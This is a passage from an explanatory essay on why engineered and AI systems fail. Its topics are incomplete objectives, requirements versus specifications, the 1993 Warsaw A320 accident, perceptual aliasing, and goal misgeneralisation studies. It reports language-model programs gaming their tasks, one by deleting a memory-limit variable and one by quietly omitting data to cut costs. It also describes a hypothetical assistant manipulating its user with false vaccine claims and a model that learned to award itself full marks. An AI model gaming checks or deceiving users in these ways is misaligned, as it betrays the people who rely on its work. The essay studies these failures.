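The guarantee requires the score to be close to the true value for every available option. Suppose that engineers test the score for the three goods only where there are between 25 and 35 units of the third good. If they add 5.46 to the score, which changes no rankings, it differs from the true value by less than half a point in that range. They might reasonably conclude that the omission is trivial. But maximising the score leads to 45 units of each of the first two goods and none of the third, where the error is 5.46, about twelve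 times as large as any in their tests.

An objective can list everything people care about and still do harm because it gets the trade-offs wrong. Suppose the score includes the third good but gives it a tenth of its proper weight. The best score is then at about 44.8, 44.8 and 0.4 units, where the true value is 14.1, still below the 14.7 at the start. With half the proper weight, the best score is at 40, 40 and 10 units, where the true value is 15.8. Cheng and colleagues also had difficulty with trade-offs, since they did not know how much balance was worth compared with speed.

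### Limits, available actions and stronger search

Setting a minimum for an omitted good can prevent most of the harm, even if nobody specifies how much that good is worth. In the example, requiring at least 10 units of the third good leads the machine to 40, 40 and 10, which is better than where it started. The requirement of one copy per expert is a minimum of this kind. But people have to think of a good before they can protect it, and in the load-balancing case the researchers thought of it only after the program had exploited the omission.

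The harm an omission can do also depends on the actions available to the program. In ordinary chess, omissions are harmless because no move affects anything outside the game. Cheng and colleagues found that their language models exploited loopholes more often, and more subtly, when they could rewrite an entire file than when they could edit only a marked part of it. They don't say how much more often, but they describe two examples. One task was to assign AI models to processors with limited memory. A language model that could rewrite the whole file deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and its program caught the resulting error and carried on. The other task was to send data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. The rewritten program left out some of the data and cut the cost by 90 per cent.

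Letting the models change only the marked part could have kept them from changing the memory limit, but this restriction also rules out good designs that need changes elsewhere. The researchers recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety.

The other condition is how hard the system optimises. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole in a slightly wrong objective, while a weaker one may miss it and end up closer to what the designers wanted. They conclude that specifying a task correctly can become more important as algorithms improve. In the table, the weaker algorithm stops at 40, 40 and 10.

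Stronger optimisation sometimes helps, however. Between the first and second rows of the table, it increased the true value. The searches by Cheng and colleagues also produced a legitimate load-balancing algorithm, which balanced the load as well as an AI company's unpublished version and took 1.51 milliseconds instead of 19.5. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a trained system may not maximise the score used to train it. If it behaves badly, the objective may have been adequate, and the fault may be in how the system learned or carried out the task.

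Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is for the machine to leave every omitted good unchanged, so that any gain in the score is a gain in true value. This is safe but can be useless. If the third good stays at 70 units, the remaining 20 are already divided between the other two in the best possible way, and the true value stays at 14.7. It is also hard to build a machine that avoids affecting many things nobody has listed.

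The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At each stage, people score the machine on the goods where a little more adds the most value for the resources it uses. At 10, 10 and 70, these are the first two goods, so the incomplete score is the right one for now. At 30, 30 and 30, an extra unit of any of the goods adds the same value, and people should stop the machine or give it a new score. The proof assumes that the machine doesn't waste resources. Without this assumption, the machine might destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain in the score, and the only way to rule out a loss would be to switch it off immediately.

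Russell would give up the fixed objective. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. The uncertainty matters only if the machine can get more evidence, because it then has a reason to let people correct it or switch it off. A machine that could learn nothing more might as well maximise the average of the possible objectives, which is itself a fixed objective.

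Revising the objective also takes time and information. Someone has to measure the third good to know when it is down to 30 units. Wiener compared the operators of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he gets no signals from them about his position. The owner of the bottle factory could have stopped production on any day of those six months, but he didn't yet know that the bottles weren't selling.

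## The view that the program's picture of the world is too small

Even with the right objective, to stop production once people stopped buying bottles, the program running Wiener's bottle factory could have bankrupted the owner if it didn't receive the sales figures. Rewording an objective doesn't give a program missing information. Some writers therefore look for the cause of such failures in the program's picture of the world. Two software researchers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, formalized this view in the 1990s.

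### Requirements in the world, specifications at the boundary

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, a computer with its software, from the environment, the part of the world where people will see and judge the machine's effects. The two interact only through the events and states they share. For example, a lift's control program can switch the motor on and detect that a sensor at the second floor has come on. The car's position and a passenger's decision to give up waiting are not shared with the machine.

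What customers want usually lies beyond that boundary. They want the car to arrive at their floor, and the program can only switch a motor. Jackson and Zave therefore keep three kinds of statement apart:

- A requirement (R) is a condition that people want the machine to bring about in the world.
- A specification (S) is a condition on the shared events and states alone, so a programmer can meet it without knowing anything else about the world.
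- A domain assumption (D) is a statement about how the world behaves whatever the machine does.

The specification is good enough if

D, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from D and S together. (Jackson writes E for the assumptions, but here E already stands for the evaluator.)

In Jackson's lift, the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts up another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that switches the motor off when the sensor comes on therefore stops the car 0.25 inches below the floor. If wear lets the car coast for 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches above the floor, even though the program still satisfies its specification.

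Jackson's "requirement" corresponds to the written objective, not the intent. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which takes its definitions from a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson, describes a requirement as "intended to express the desires of the customer", but it may fail to do so. Such a requirement must also be about the world. The key-value store's rule that a read must return the last write concerns only inputs and outputs, so Jackson would class it as a specification. Zave writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

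Domain assumptions are part of the world model, so a false assumption is a gap in that model. The formula also helps identify a mistake that is easy to miss. The assumptions can be true and the program can meet its specification, but the requirement may still not follow from the assumptions and specification together. Testing the program against its specification would never reveal this.

In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde gives the example of an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to leave. The program can't detect that intention, so it is specified to release the brake when the engine speeds up. This works only if the engine speeds up when, and only when, someone presses the accelerator. But starting the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so it might release the brake too. If the program ignored engine speed whenever the air conditioning was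 on, the brake would stay on even when the driver did want to leave. A separate button avoids both errors because it gives the program an input that depends on the driver's decision.

Van Lamsweerde adds that the assumptions and the specification must be consistent with each other. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so engineers who started from contradictory assumptions could "prove" that their system met every requirement.

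### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) explains why the aircraft was slow to brake.

The A320 has spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift and put more weight on the wheels. Once the crew had selected them, they extended only if either both main landing-gear struts were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or the main wheels on both sides were turning at the equivalent of more than 72 knots. The thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, opened only if both struts were compressed. These conditions kept the devices from opening in flight,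 and the crew could not override them.

For the spoilers, Jackson and Zave's three statements would be roughly as follows:

- Requirement: the spoilers extend once the aircraft has landed and stay in while it is flying.
- Specification: extend the selected spoilers if both struts signal compression or both wheel sensors signal more than 72 knots.
- Domain assumption: an aircraft that has landed compresses both struts or spins the wheels on both sides that fast, and an aircraft in flight does neither.

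For nine seconds, the domain assumption about landed aircraft was false. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right main wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway, but the aircraft did not record contact on the left until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots.

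The same circumstances kept both the strut condition and its apparent backup, the wheel-speed condition, from being met. *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) estimates that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both struts takes at least 12.6 tonnes, so even a level landing would not have met the strut condition at that speed. With so little weight on them, the worn tyres were also more likely to aquaplane, sliding over the water without spinning up.

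Teachers of software engineering often tell a simpler version. In Godfrey, Berry and Trefler's *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023), the reversers depend on pulses from the turning wheels, so the false assumption is that an aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning. Van Lamsweerde gives the same assumption and credits the example to Jackson. This version illustrates the formula well, but it doesn't match the commission's account, in which the reversers depend only on the struts. Better grip on the wet runway could have released the reversers only indirectly, by letting the spoilers extend and push the aircraft down onto its struts.

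The pilots' manual obscured the difference between a landing and the signals used to detect one. It said the spoilers extend "At MLG touch down" (MLG is the main landing gear). In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin proposes listing every variable that represents a condition in the world and adding a matching variable with "sensed" in front of its name. "Sensed touchdown" would remind the reader that the computer tests a signal. McDermott objected to calling a loop "UNDERSTAND" for a similar reason.

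Even with perfect sensors, the program would have needed a definition of landing. For part of the nine seconds, the aircraft was running on its right main wheels and nose wheel, with the wings carrying most of its weight. Jackson warns against basing a description on an everyday word just because it is convenient, and asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. One could similarly ask whether an aircraft on two of its three sets of wheels is on the ground.

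### How much the braking logic mattered

The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said that design features had "also affected" their actions. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) object that the commission's conclusions omit fundamental causal factors found in the body of its report.

*An Example of Why-Because Analysis* describes a test for whether one event was a necessary cause of another. It was if the later event would not have happened without it, had everything else stayed the same. Leyman's estimates allow a rough version of this test for Warsaw. They show how far from the start of the runway the aircraft would have stopped if one thing had been different.

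| Single change | Stopping point |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Tailwind reduced to the permitted 10 knots | 2,955 m |
| No aquaplaning | 2,910 m |
| No delay in the spoilers and brakes | 2,745 m |
| Airspeed at 50 feet only 20 knots above normal | 2,700 m |

Without the delay, the aircraft would have stopped with about 55 metres to spare. A somewhat slower approach would also have kept it on the runway. Leyman gives 2,510 metres as the result of different braking logic, but the calculation in his table also removes the aquaplaning. Removing only the delay gives a smaller improvement, which is the fairer estimate of the logic's effect. Calculating the effects of the delay and the aquaplaning separately also ignores a connection between them, since without aquaplaning the wheels would have spun up and there might have been no delay.

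Leyman concludes that the crew's decisions, the design and the conditions at the airport were all potential causes, and that looking for a single cause isn't useful. Engineers also disagreed about what to call the design's part in the accident. Ladkin (1996) reports that the safety researcher Peter Mellor regarded a software bug as just a design fault in software. Mellor pointed out that engineers could have changed either the program or the load needed to close the landing gear switch at Warsaw. Leyman, who had worked on that landing gear, replied that undesirable behaviour doesn't always mean a design fault, because users have to operate a system reasonably.

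Nothing in these accounts suggests that the program broke its specification, so the design's part in the accident was a model gap. Engineers who treated it as a software bug would look for code that departs from the specification, and they might not find any.

### Two situations with the same input

Jackson gives an example of a requirement that no program could meet. A lift should cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out before reaching the requested floor. Suppose two people get in, one presses 5 and the other presses 7, and one of them gets out at floor 3. The lift should cancel 5 if the person who pressed 5 has left, and 7 if the other person has. Ordinary lift equipment sends the same signals in both cases, so the program cannot tell which request to cancel.

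AI researchers call this problem *perceptual aliasing*. Let w be a state of the world, o(w) the input that the program receives in that state, and A(w) the set of actions that would be right there. Two states w₁ and w₂ are aliased if

o(w₁) = o(w₂) and A(w₁) ∩ A(w₂) = ∅

The second part means that no action is right in both states. A program is a rule π that selects an action from its input. No such rule can be right in both states, and the proof takes two lines:

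1. Both states give the same input x, so the program takes the same action, π(x), in both.
2. If π(x) were right in both, it would belong to both A(w₁) and A(w₂), but these sets have no member in common.

The proof holds however complicated the rule is and however much computing power it uses. Memory helps only if the program's earlier inputs differed between w₁ and w₂, because otherwise x can stand for the whole history of inputs and the proof still applies. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either. The probabilities of being right in w₁ and in w₂ add up to at most 1, so a program that is right nine times out of ten in one state is right at most once in ten in the other.

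A better objective doesn't help either. Even if engineers write a score that distinguishes the two states perfectly and always rewards the right action, they or a training process can only use it to choose among rules that each take the same action in both states. The highest-scoring rule is therefore still wrong in at least one of them. The lift's owners could describe exactly which request to cancel, but the lift still couldn't tell which passenger had left.

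The objective affects which mistake the program makes. Suppose that extending the spoilers in flight is 1,000 times as bad as failing to extend them after landing. The best rule then extends them only if the inputs make it more than about 99.9 per cent likely that the aircraft has landed. A rule that strict will sometimes delay the spoilers after a landing, even if its designers weighed the dangers correctly.

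Removing the aliasing requires changing the program's input or what counts as a right action. A lift that read identity cards could register who had left. Some programs can ask a person, and if asking is acceptable in both states, the states are no longer aliased by this definition.

At Warsaw, the information may already have been on board. The aircraft recorded contact on the nose wheel six seconds before it recorded contact on the left main wheels. Leyman notes that the later A330 and A340 required contact on only one main leg and the nose leg. To the rule that the A320 used, an aircraft rolling on its right and nose wheels could look the same as one that had touched a single wheel and was about to bounce. A rule that also used the nose-wheel signal could have told them apart. Before adding a sensor, engineers can therefore check whether the program is ignoring a signal that the system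 already has. (Drone software faces a similar problem when it has to detect a landing.)

### Cholera and measles

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, examined MYCIN, a 1970s program that used doctors' answers to its questions to advise them on bacterial infections such as meningitis. MYCIN had terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for doctors, hospitals or death.

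McCarthy considered a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of cholera before the two weeks were over. People with cholera lose fluid very fast, and replacing it is the urgent part of the treatment.

Adding "keep the patient alive" to the objective would have changed nothing, because none of the program's rules connected a treatment to the patient's survival. Its makers would first have had to represent dehydration and how an illness develops over time.

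McCarthy didn't think this made MYCIN useless. A doctor would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the program relied on the domain assumption that its user was a doctor who would deal with everything except the choice of antibiotic. A patient who followed the same advice at home without a doctor could die.

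Douglas Lenat, who led a decades-long project to write down common-sense knowledge for computers, gave a sillier example. Someone uses a program for diagnosing skin diseases on a rusty car. They truthfully answer that the body has reddish-brown spots, and the program diagnoses measles. The car and a child with measles are aliased because they produce the same answers but call for different actions. The program's makers had no reason to make it ask whether the patient was alive, since in a clinic the answer would always have been yes.

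Asking whether the patient is alive would exclude the car but not a child with paint on their skin. A spreadsheet has the same limitation when it has no place to record whether an amount comes from a signed contract or a guess.

### Why the assumptions never run out

Two problems from logic-based AI show why adding more facts to a program's picture is harder than it sounds.

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem* in 1969. A program that plans by logical deduction needs statements of what each action changes and what it leaves alone. The statement that a robot has moved a block to the table doesn't imply that the block is still red. With 20 actions and 100 properties, programmers might need nearly 2,000 statements that a particular action doesn't change a particular property. They can replace these with a general rule that nothing changes except what the description lists,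 but the rule is itself an assumption about the domain, and it fails whenever the description leaves out an effect. Ladkin wrote in 1996 that the most successful approaches at the time built notions of cause into the logic.

McCarthy gave the name *qualification problem* to the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to work. Turning the key starts a car if the tank has fuel, the battery is charged, and nobody has pushed a potato into the exhaust pipe. Someone can always add another condition. Jackson describes the same difficulty for requirements, where any general statement engineers make about the world around a machine may have endless exceptions.

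Godfrey and colleagues use traffic lights as an example. The requirement is that cars on crossing roads don't collide. Lights that never show green in both directions meet it only if drivers obey them and the cars' brakes work. Engineers could drop the assumption about drivers by having steel walls rise from the road on red, but the system would still depend on the machinery and the electricity supply. Godfrey and colleagues advise asking how likely each assumption is to fail and how serious a failure would be. Where power cuts are common, for example, the specification might include a backup battery that keeps the lights flashing red in every direction.

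When a proof of D, S ⊢ R fails, engineers can demand more of the program, assume more about the world or ask for less. Assuming more is often the cheapest choice because it requires no new code or equipment, but it makes nobody safer unless the new assumption is true or someone makes it true.

### What a proof of correctness proves

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith applied a related argument to all proofs about programs. He began with an incident in October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up the rising moon. The officers who assessed the warning decided an attack was unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

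According to Smith, anyone who writes a program first adopts a model, a way of dividing part of the world into objects and properties while ignoring the rest. They write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof of correctness shows that the program agrees with the specification, but the finished system acts on the world itself, including what the model leaves out. The designers of the warning system had not allowed for the moon, so a proof that their program followed its specification would not have prevented the false alarm.

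Smith therefore thought "correct" was a misleading word, because such a proof shows that two descriptions are consistent with each other. A proof can only use statements, so proving that the model fits the world would require first describing the world, and that description would be another model.

Godfrey and colleagues also give the example of a railway crossing where the gate must start lowering when a train is 200 metres away. The engineers assume that the gate takes 10 seconds to come down and that trains travel at less than 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. From these assumptions, they can prove that the gate will be down before the train arrives. But a train travelling at 90 kilometres per hour covers the 200 metres in 8 seconds and reaches the crossing before the gate is down. The proof is still valid because it covers only trains slower than 72 kilometres per hour.

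Computers can now check far longer proofs than they could in 1985, but more reliable checking doesn't make a proof's assumptions more likely to be true. Proofs are still quite useful even if Smith is right. From the proof for the crossing, for example, the railway learns exactly which speed limit it has to enforce. As Godfrey and colleagues put it, we can prove things about a model with mathematics, but we need evidence from the world to show that the model is right.

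Engineers can also change the world to fit the model. Jackson points out that people may disagree about whether one car hit another, but not about whether someone hit a key on a keyboard, because engineers designed the keyboard so that the answer is clear. The instructions in a computer's manual are reliable for the same reason. Lift shafts and railway tracks restrict how lifts and trains can move, so a simple description of that movement is usually true.

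### Narrowness depends on the use

The obvious objection to this view is that every useful program leaves out nearly everything about the world. A payroll program doesn't need to record how tall the employees are, and a lift can stop level with the floor without any data on why its passengers are travelling. Leaving things out also lets people write, test and understand a program. Anyone who calls a program's picture of the world too small has to say what the program is used for.

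Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, illustrates this with a door lock that opens when someone enters a valid password. It may work well in an office, where people remember their passwords and keep them private. In a care home, residents who can't remember their passwords may share them, and the same program no longer keeps out unauthorised people. Easterbrook adds that designers sometimes adopt an assumption they know people will break somewhere, because it makes the design simpler. This deliberately restricts where the system should be used, and the designers need to write the assumption down.

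Giving a program a wider picture of the world can also create new dangers. Ladkin describes how an X-31 research aircraft crashed in January 1995 after ice blocked the tube that measured air pressure. Ice in such tubes is common even on small aircraft like his own Piper, but the X-31 fed the readings directly into its flight-control computer, so bad data could cause a loss of control. Every input a program uses adds a domain assumption that the reading is right. The aircraft's engineers had deliberately left the tube unheated, and Mary Shafer, an engineer at the NASA centre that flew it, regarded the crash as an operational mishap rather than a software bug.

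The A320's braking logic can be defended in the same way. Leyman calculated that it would work, with the wings level, at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. The aircraft was flying 29 knots above that speed shortly before landing. By that standard the logic was adequate for its intended use, and the crew went outside it. But Lufthansa and Airbus in effect described different intended uses, and the logic suited Airbus's better. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots in windshear, which left a margin of 3 knots, while Airbus's allowed only 15, which left 8. Leyman thought 3 knots was too little in such gusty winds.

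The reply therefore succeeds only if people know where a program's assumptions stop being true and can tell when they have passed that point. The program can't always warn them, because a situation outside its limits may give the same input as one inside them. The two-line proof then applies again, since the right action is to carry on inside the limits and to stop or raise an alarm outside them. At Warsaw, the cockpit instruments did show a tailwind stronger than the permitted 10 knots, but the braking logic had no condition for wind, and the crew didn't act on the display.

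## The view that training instils a goal nobody wrote

Engineers wrote the A320's braking rule by hand, so anyone could read it and look for landings it didn't cover. A neural network's rule instead comes from a training process, which adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, until its outputs score well on a set of examples. Some researchers think this adds another way to fail. Even if the objective is correct and the inputs contain everything that matters, the network may learn to pursue something else, and nobody notices until conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes such a network as acting as though it had an unintended goal "despite receiving correct feedback during training".

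### Why the score leaves the goal open

Suppose training could produce either of two networks. Network f₁ does what its designers want everywhere, while f₂ does so only in situations like those in training:

s(f₁, D_train) = s(f₂, D_train)

s(f₁, D_new) > s(f₂, D_new)

Here s is the score, D_train is the training data and D_new is the data the network receives later. Training uses only D_train, so the score does not favour f₁. Like the lift in Jackson's example, which got the same signals whichever passenger left, a training process that compares only scores cannot distinguish two networks with equal scores. Which one it produces depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a type of network and training method to find some solutions more easily than others, and partly on chance, since training usually starts from random weights.

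More data of the same kind won't help. If the coin in a computer game always lies at the right-hand end of the level, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same reward on a thousand levels or a million. A level with the coin somewhere else would separate them. (The trained version of Alexander's robot had the same trouble with blue dye and cancer.)

An agent can learn an unintended goal even when that goal and the intended one earn different scores in training. In a simple grid world, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples, which earned it a point each, and avoid monsters, which lost it a point per collision. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful. When the agent then ran for 200 steps, it often destroyed all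 the monsters early on but kept collecting shields, and it got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Because training rewarded apples and never shields, the data was enough to tell the two goals apart, but an agent that overvalued shields could still score well over 25 steps. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

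### Ability without the intended goal

Rudner and Toner used the mug-moving robot to illustrate the ideal, design and revealed levels. Shah and colleagues apply these three levels to objectives, with the training score as the design objective. Specification gaming comes from a difference between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralisation from a difference between the design and revealed objectives. The revealed objective depends on the setting, because behaviour that fits several goals in training may fit only one of them later.

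A network that simply breaks down in a new setting also departs from its design objective. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases by setting three conditions. In the new setting, the network must be able to achieve the intended goal, its behaviour must not fit that goal, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. They provisionally count an ability as present if a better prompt or a little extra training could bring it out quickly compared with teaching it from scratch. Following Dennett, they judge goals by behaviour and don't require the network to represent a goal internally.

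In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. During training, a partner bot often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which was a loss of ability. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered around obstacles as well as before, but it followed the partner and kept incurring penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included its own past rewards.

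The example meets their test less clearly than it first seems to, because the abilities they list for this agent are moving around and imitating another agent. Once the partner was unreliable, the intended goal required the agent to work out the right order alone, and neither ability amounts to that.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agent could still get past the enemies and obstacles, so it had not lost its ability to play.

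In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. An agent heading right will often run into a coin by accident. The replication suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava, in which case the coin itself had no influence.

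Langosco and colleagues had checked for such accidents by measuring how often an agent would have hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than this baseline would predict, even when it had always been at the end in training, so the coin seems to have had some effect on them. The failure also became rarer as the training levels became more varied. Shah and colleagues also prevented it by adding variety. In the terms of Krentsel and colleagues, adding variety repairs a model gap. Rewording the reward would not have helped, because it was already correctly given for reaching the coin.

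### Why a maze agent preferred yellow

CoinRun shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal of two, but not why it learns that one. A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues led to a better explanation. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem, as if it had learned to seek yellow objects rather than lines.

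Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the original comparison wasn't quite fair, because shrinking the image for the agent made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. A training run then took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes.

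The researchers measured each agent's preference as the share of episodes in which it reached one object before the other, and its ability as the average length of an episode. Episodes lasted about 4 steps for a trained agent and about 96 for a random one. Agents heading for a line stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so the researchers counted reaching an object first in 80 per cent of episodes as a full preference.

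The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line, varying only the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the training levels. Most kept their ability and strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost their ability.

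The explanation is how a computer stores colour. The agent received three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is represented by red and green together.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

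An agent could earn full reward by learning to find the yellow line through either the red channel or the green one. In the green channel, a green line and a yellow gem are equally bright, and the agent presumably chooses the line because its shape is familiar. An agent that uses the red channel gets a strong signal only from the gem. The blue line gives no signal in either channel.

By this reasoning, red and green lines should have produced similar results, but at first they didn't. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the background textures, which are not evenly spread across the three channels. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the two colours became much more similar. Given a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference.

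If the channel explains the preference for yellow gems, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the gem to the red line. They did, though the relationship accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

In a further test, 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels. Only one was highly capable yet strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than a random agent whenever both lines were in a single channel. An engineer who trained one agent, or even ten, would probably never have seen either of these behaviours.

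The red line and the yellow gem gave the agent different inputs, so this is not perceptual aliasing, and a rule based on shape could have told them apart. The representation held enough information for the task, but it also affected which rule the agent learned. The red-green-blue format, designed for displaying images, gave the network two easy ways to find the goal, and the seed influenced which one it used. The researchers add that their mazes may have been too simple for an agent to learn anything worth calling a concept of colour or shape.

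### Goals left over from earlier training

In a later maze study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects in three colours and four shapes. Shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did, which contradicts the idea that colour generally has more influence. They attribute the result to the type of network, which other researchers had already found to favour shape. The 2023 agents also learned from red, green and blue pixels, so this input format alone doesn't determine which feature matters.

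Brown and Young were mainly interested in agents trained on one goal and then another, as developers train language models in stages. They gave 108 agents every pairing of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that none had met in training. Training had never asked the agents to choose between objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, the researchers gave each object a score and assumed that

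P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

If A scores one point above B and B scores one point above C, an agent is expected to choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The preferences, which nobody had specified, were therefore fairly consistent.

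Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second. The researchers' model of this treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises that sum to a fixed level and shares the increase among the object's features. Suppose the level is 4, all features start at zero and the shares are equal. (In the full model, some features gain faster than others and training on one can affect another.)

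| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |

After the first stage in the last row, a red ring is already worth 2 because it is red, so it needs only 2 more, split between red and ring. Although the agent's latest goal was a ring, it will tend to choose a black cross over a black ring. Reversing the order of the stages reverses this preference. An evaluator who knew only the final objective would predict the wrong choice.

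With 57 parameters fitted to 298 agents, the model predicted preferences better than the alternatives the researchers tried. It also worked for agents trained in two stages when fitted only to agents trained in one. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the order can explain only a small part of the variation. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to extra seeds, but rare outliers like those among the 512 agents would be hard to recognise in such data.

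### Whether the failure deserves its own name

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers already used the word *underspecification* for training data that fit several solutions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite work by D'Amour and colleagues (2022), who retrained models with different seeds and got the same test results but different behaviour on unfamiliar data. Image classifiers have long relied on the wrong clue, such as snow in the background of a photograph of a wolf, or a ruler beside a skin lesion. Langosco and colleagues first called the problem in CoinRun "objective robustness failure", then took the term "goal misgeneralisation" from Shah and colleagues.

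The sceptics are right about the mechanism. Shah and colleagues agree with them, describing goal misgeneralisation as a strict subset of generalisation failures and saying it arises because the feedback is underspecified. One could also dispute that the feedback was "correct". If the training environment is part of the design specification, as Kenton and colleagues hold, putting every coin at the end of the level was a misspecification.

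Shah and colleagues defend the narrower category on the grounds that a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than a broken one. In the game with the spheres, an agent that did nothing or moved at random usually ended with 0 or 1 points, while the one that skilfully followed the wrong partner kept losing points. They also imagine an assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants for a user called Alice. When Alice asks for a video call instead, the assistant uses its conversational skill to talk her into going out, and gives her false information about vaccines.

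Competently pursuing the wrong goal isn't always more harmful than losing competence. A drone that can no longer fly may fall on someone, while one that flies to the wrong field may just land there. The argument works best where doing nothing is safe. Another reason to keep the category is that performance tests can miss the failure. In the maze study, an average episode length of 4 steps didn't show whether an agent was heading for the gem or the line. An engineer who measured only speed would have caught the broken agents but passed the ones with the wrong goal.

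### Language models and varied training

Language models can fail in this way without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before calculating an answer. It also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it often asked for the value of 6. Every example had contained unknowns, so the examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question".

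It is harder to show that the feedback was right in larger training programmes. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then answered harmful ones the same way. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

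Chance still matters in newer models. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on the same prompts in the same order, using 60 random seeds across two versions of the set-up. All the copies ended up somewhat different. Some claimed to have feelings, and one learned to say that its answer deserved full marks. The models chose their own rewards, so this toy project shows how much a seed can change but not how training on a correct objective goes wrong.

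The usual remedy, more varied training, may favour a different unintended goal. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning (RL) makes AI models more likely to seek reward.

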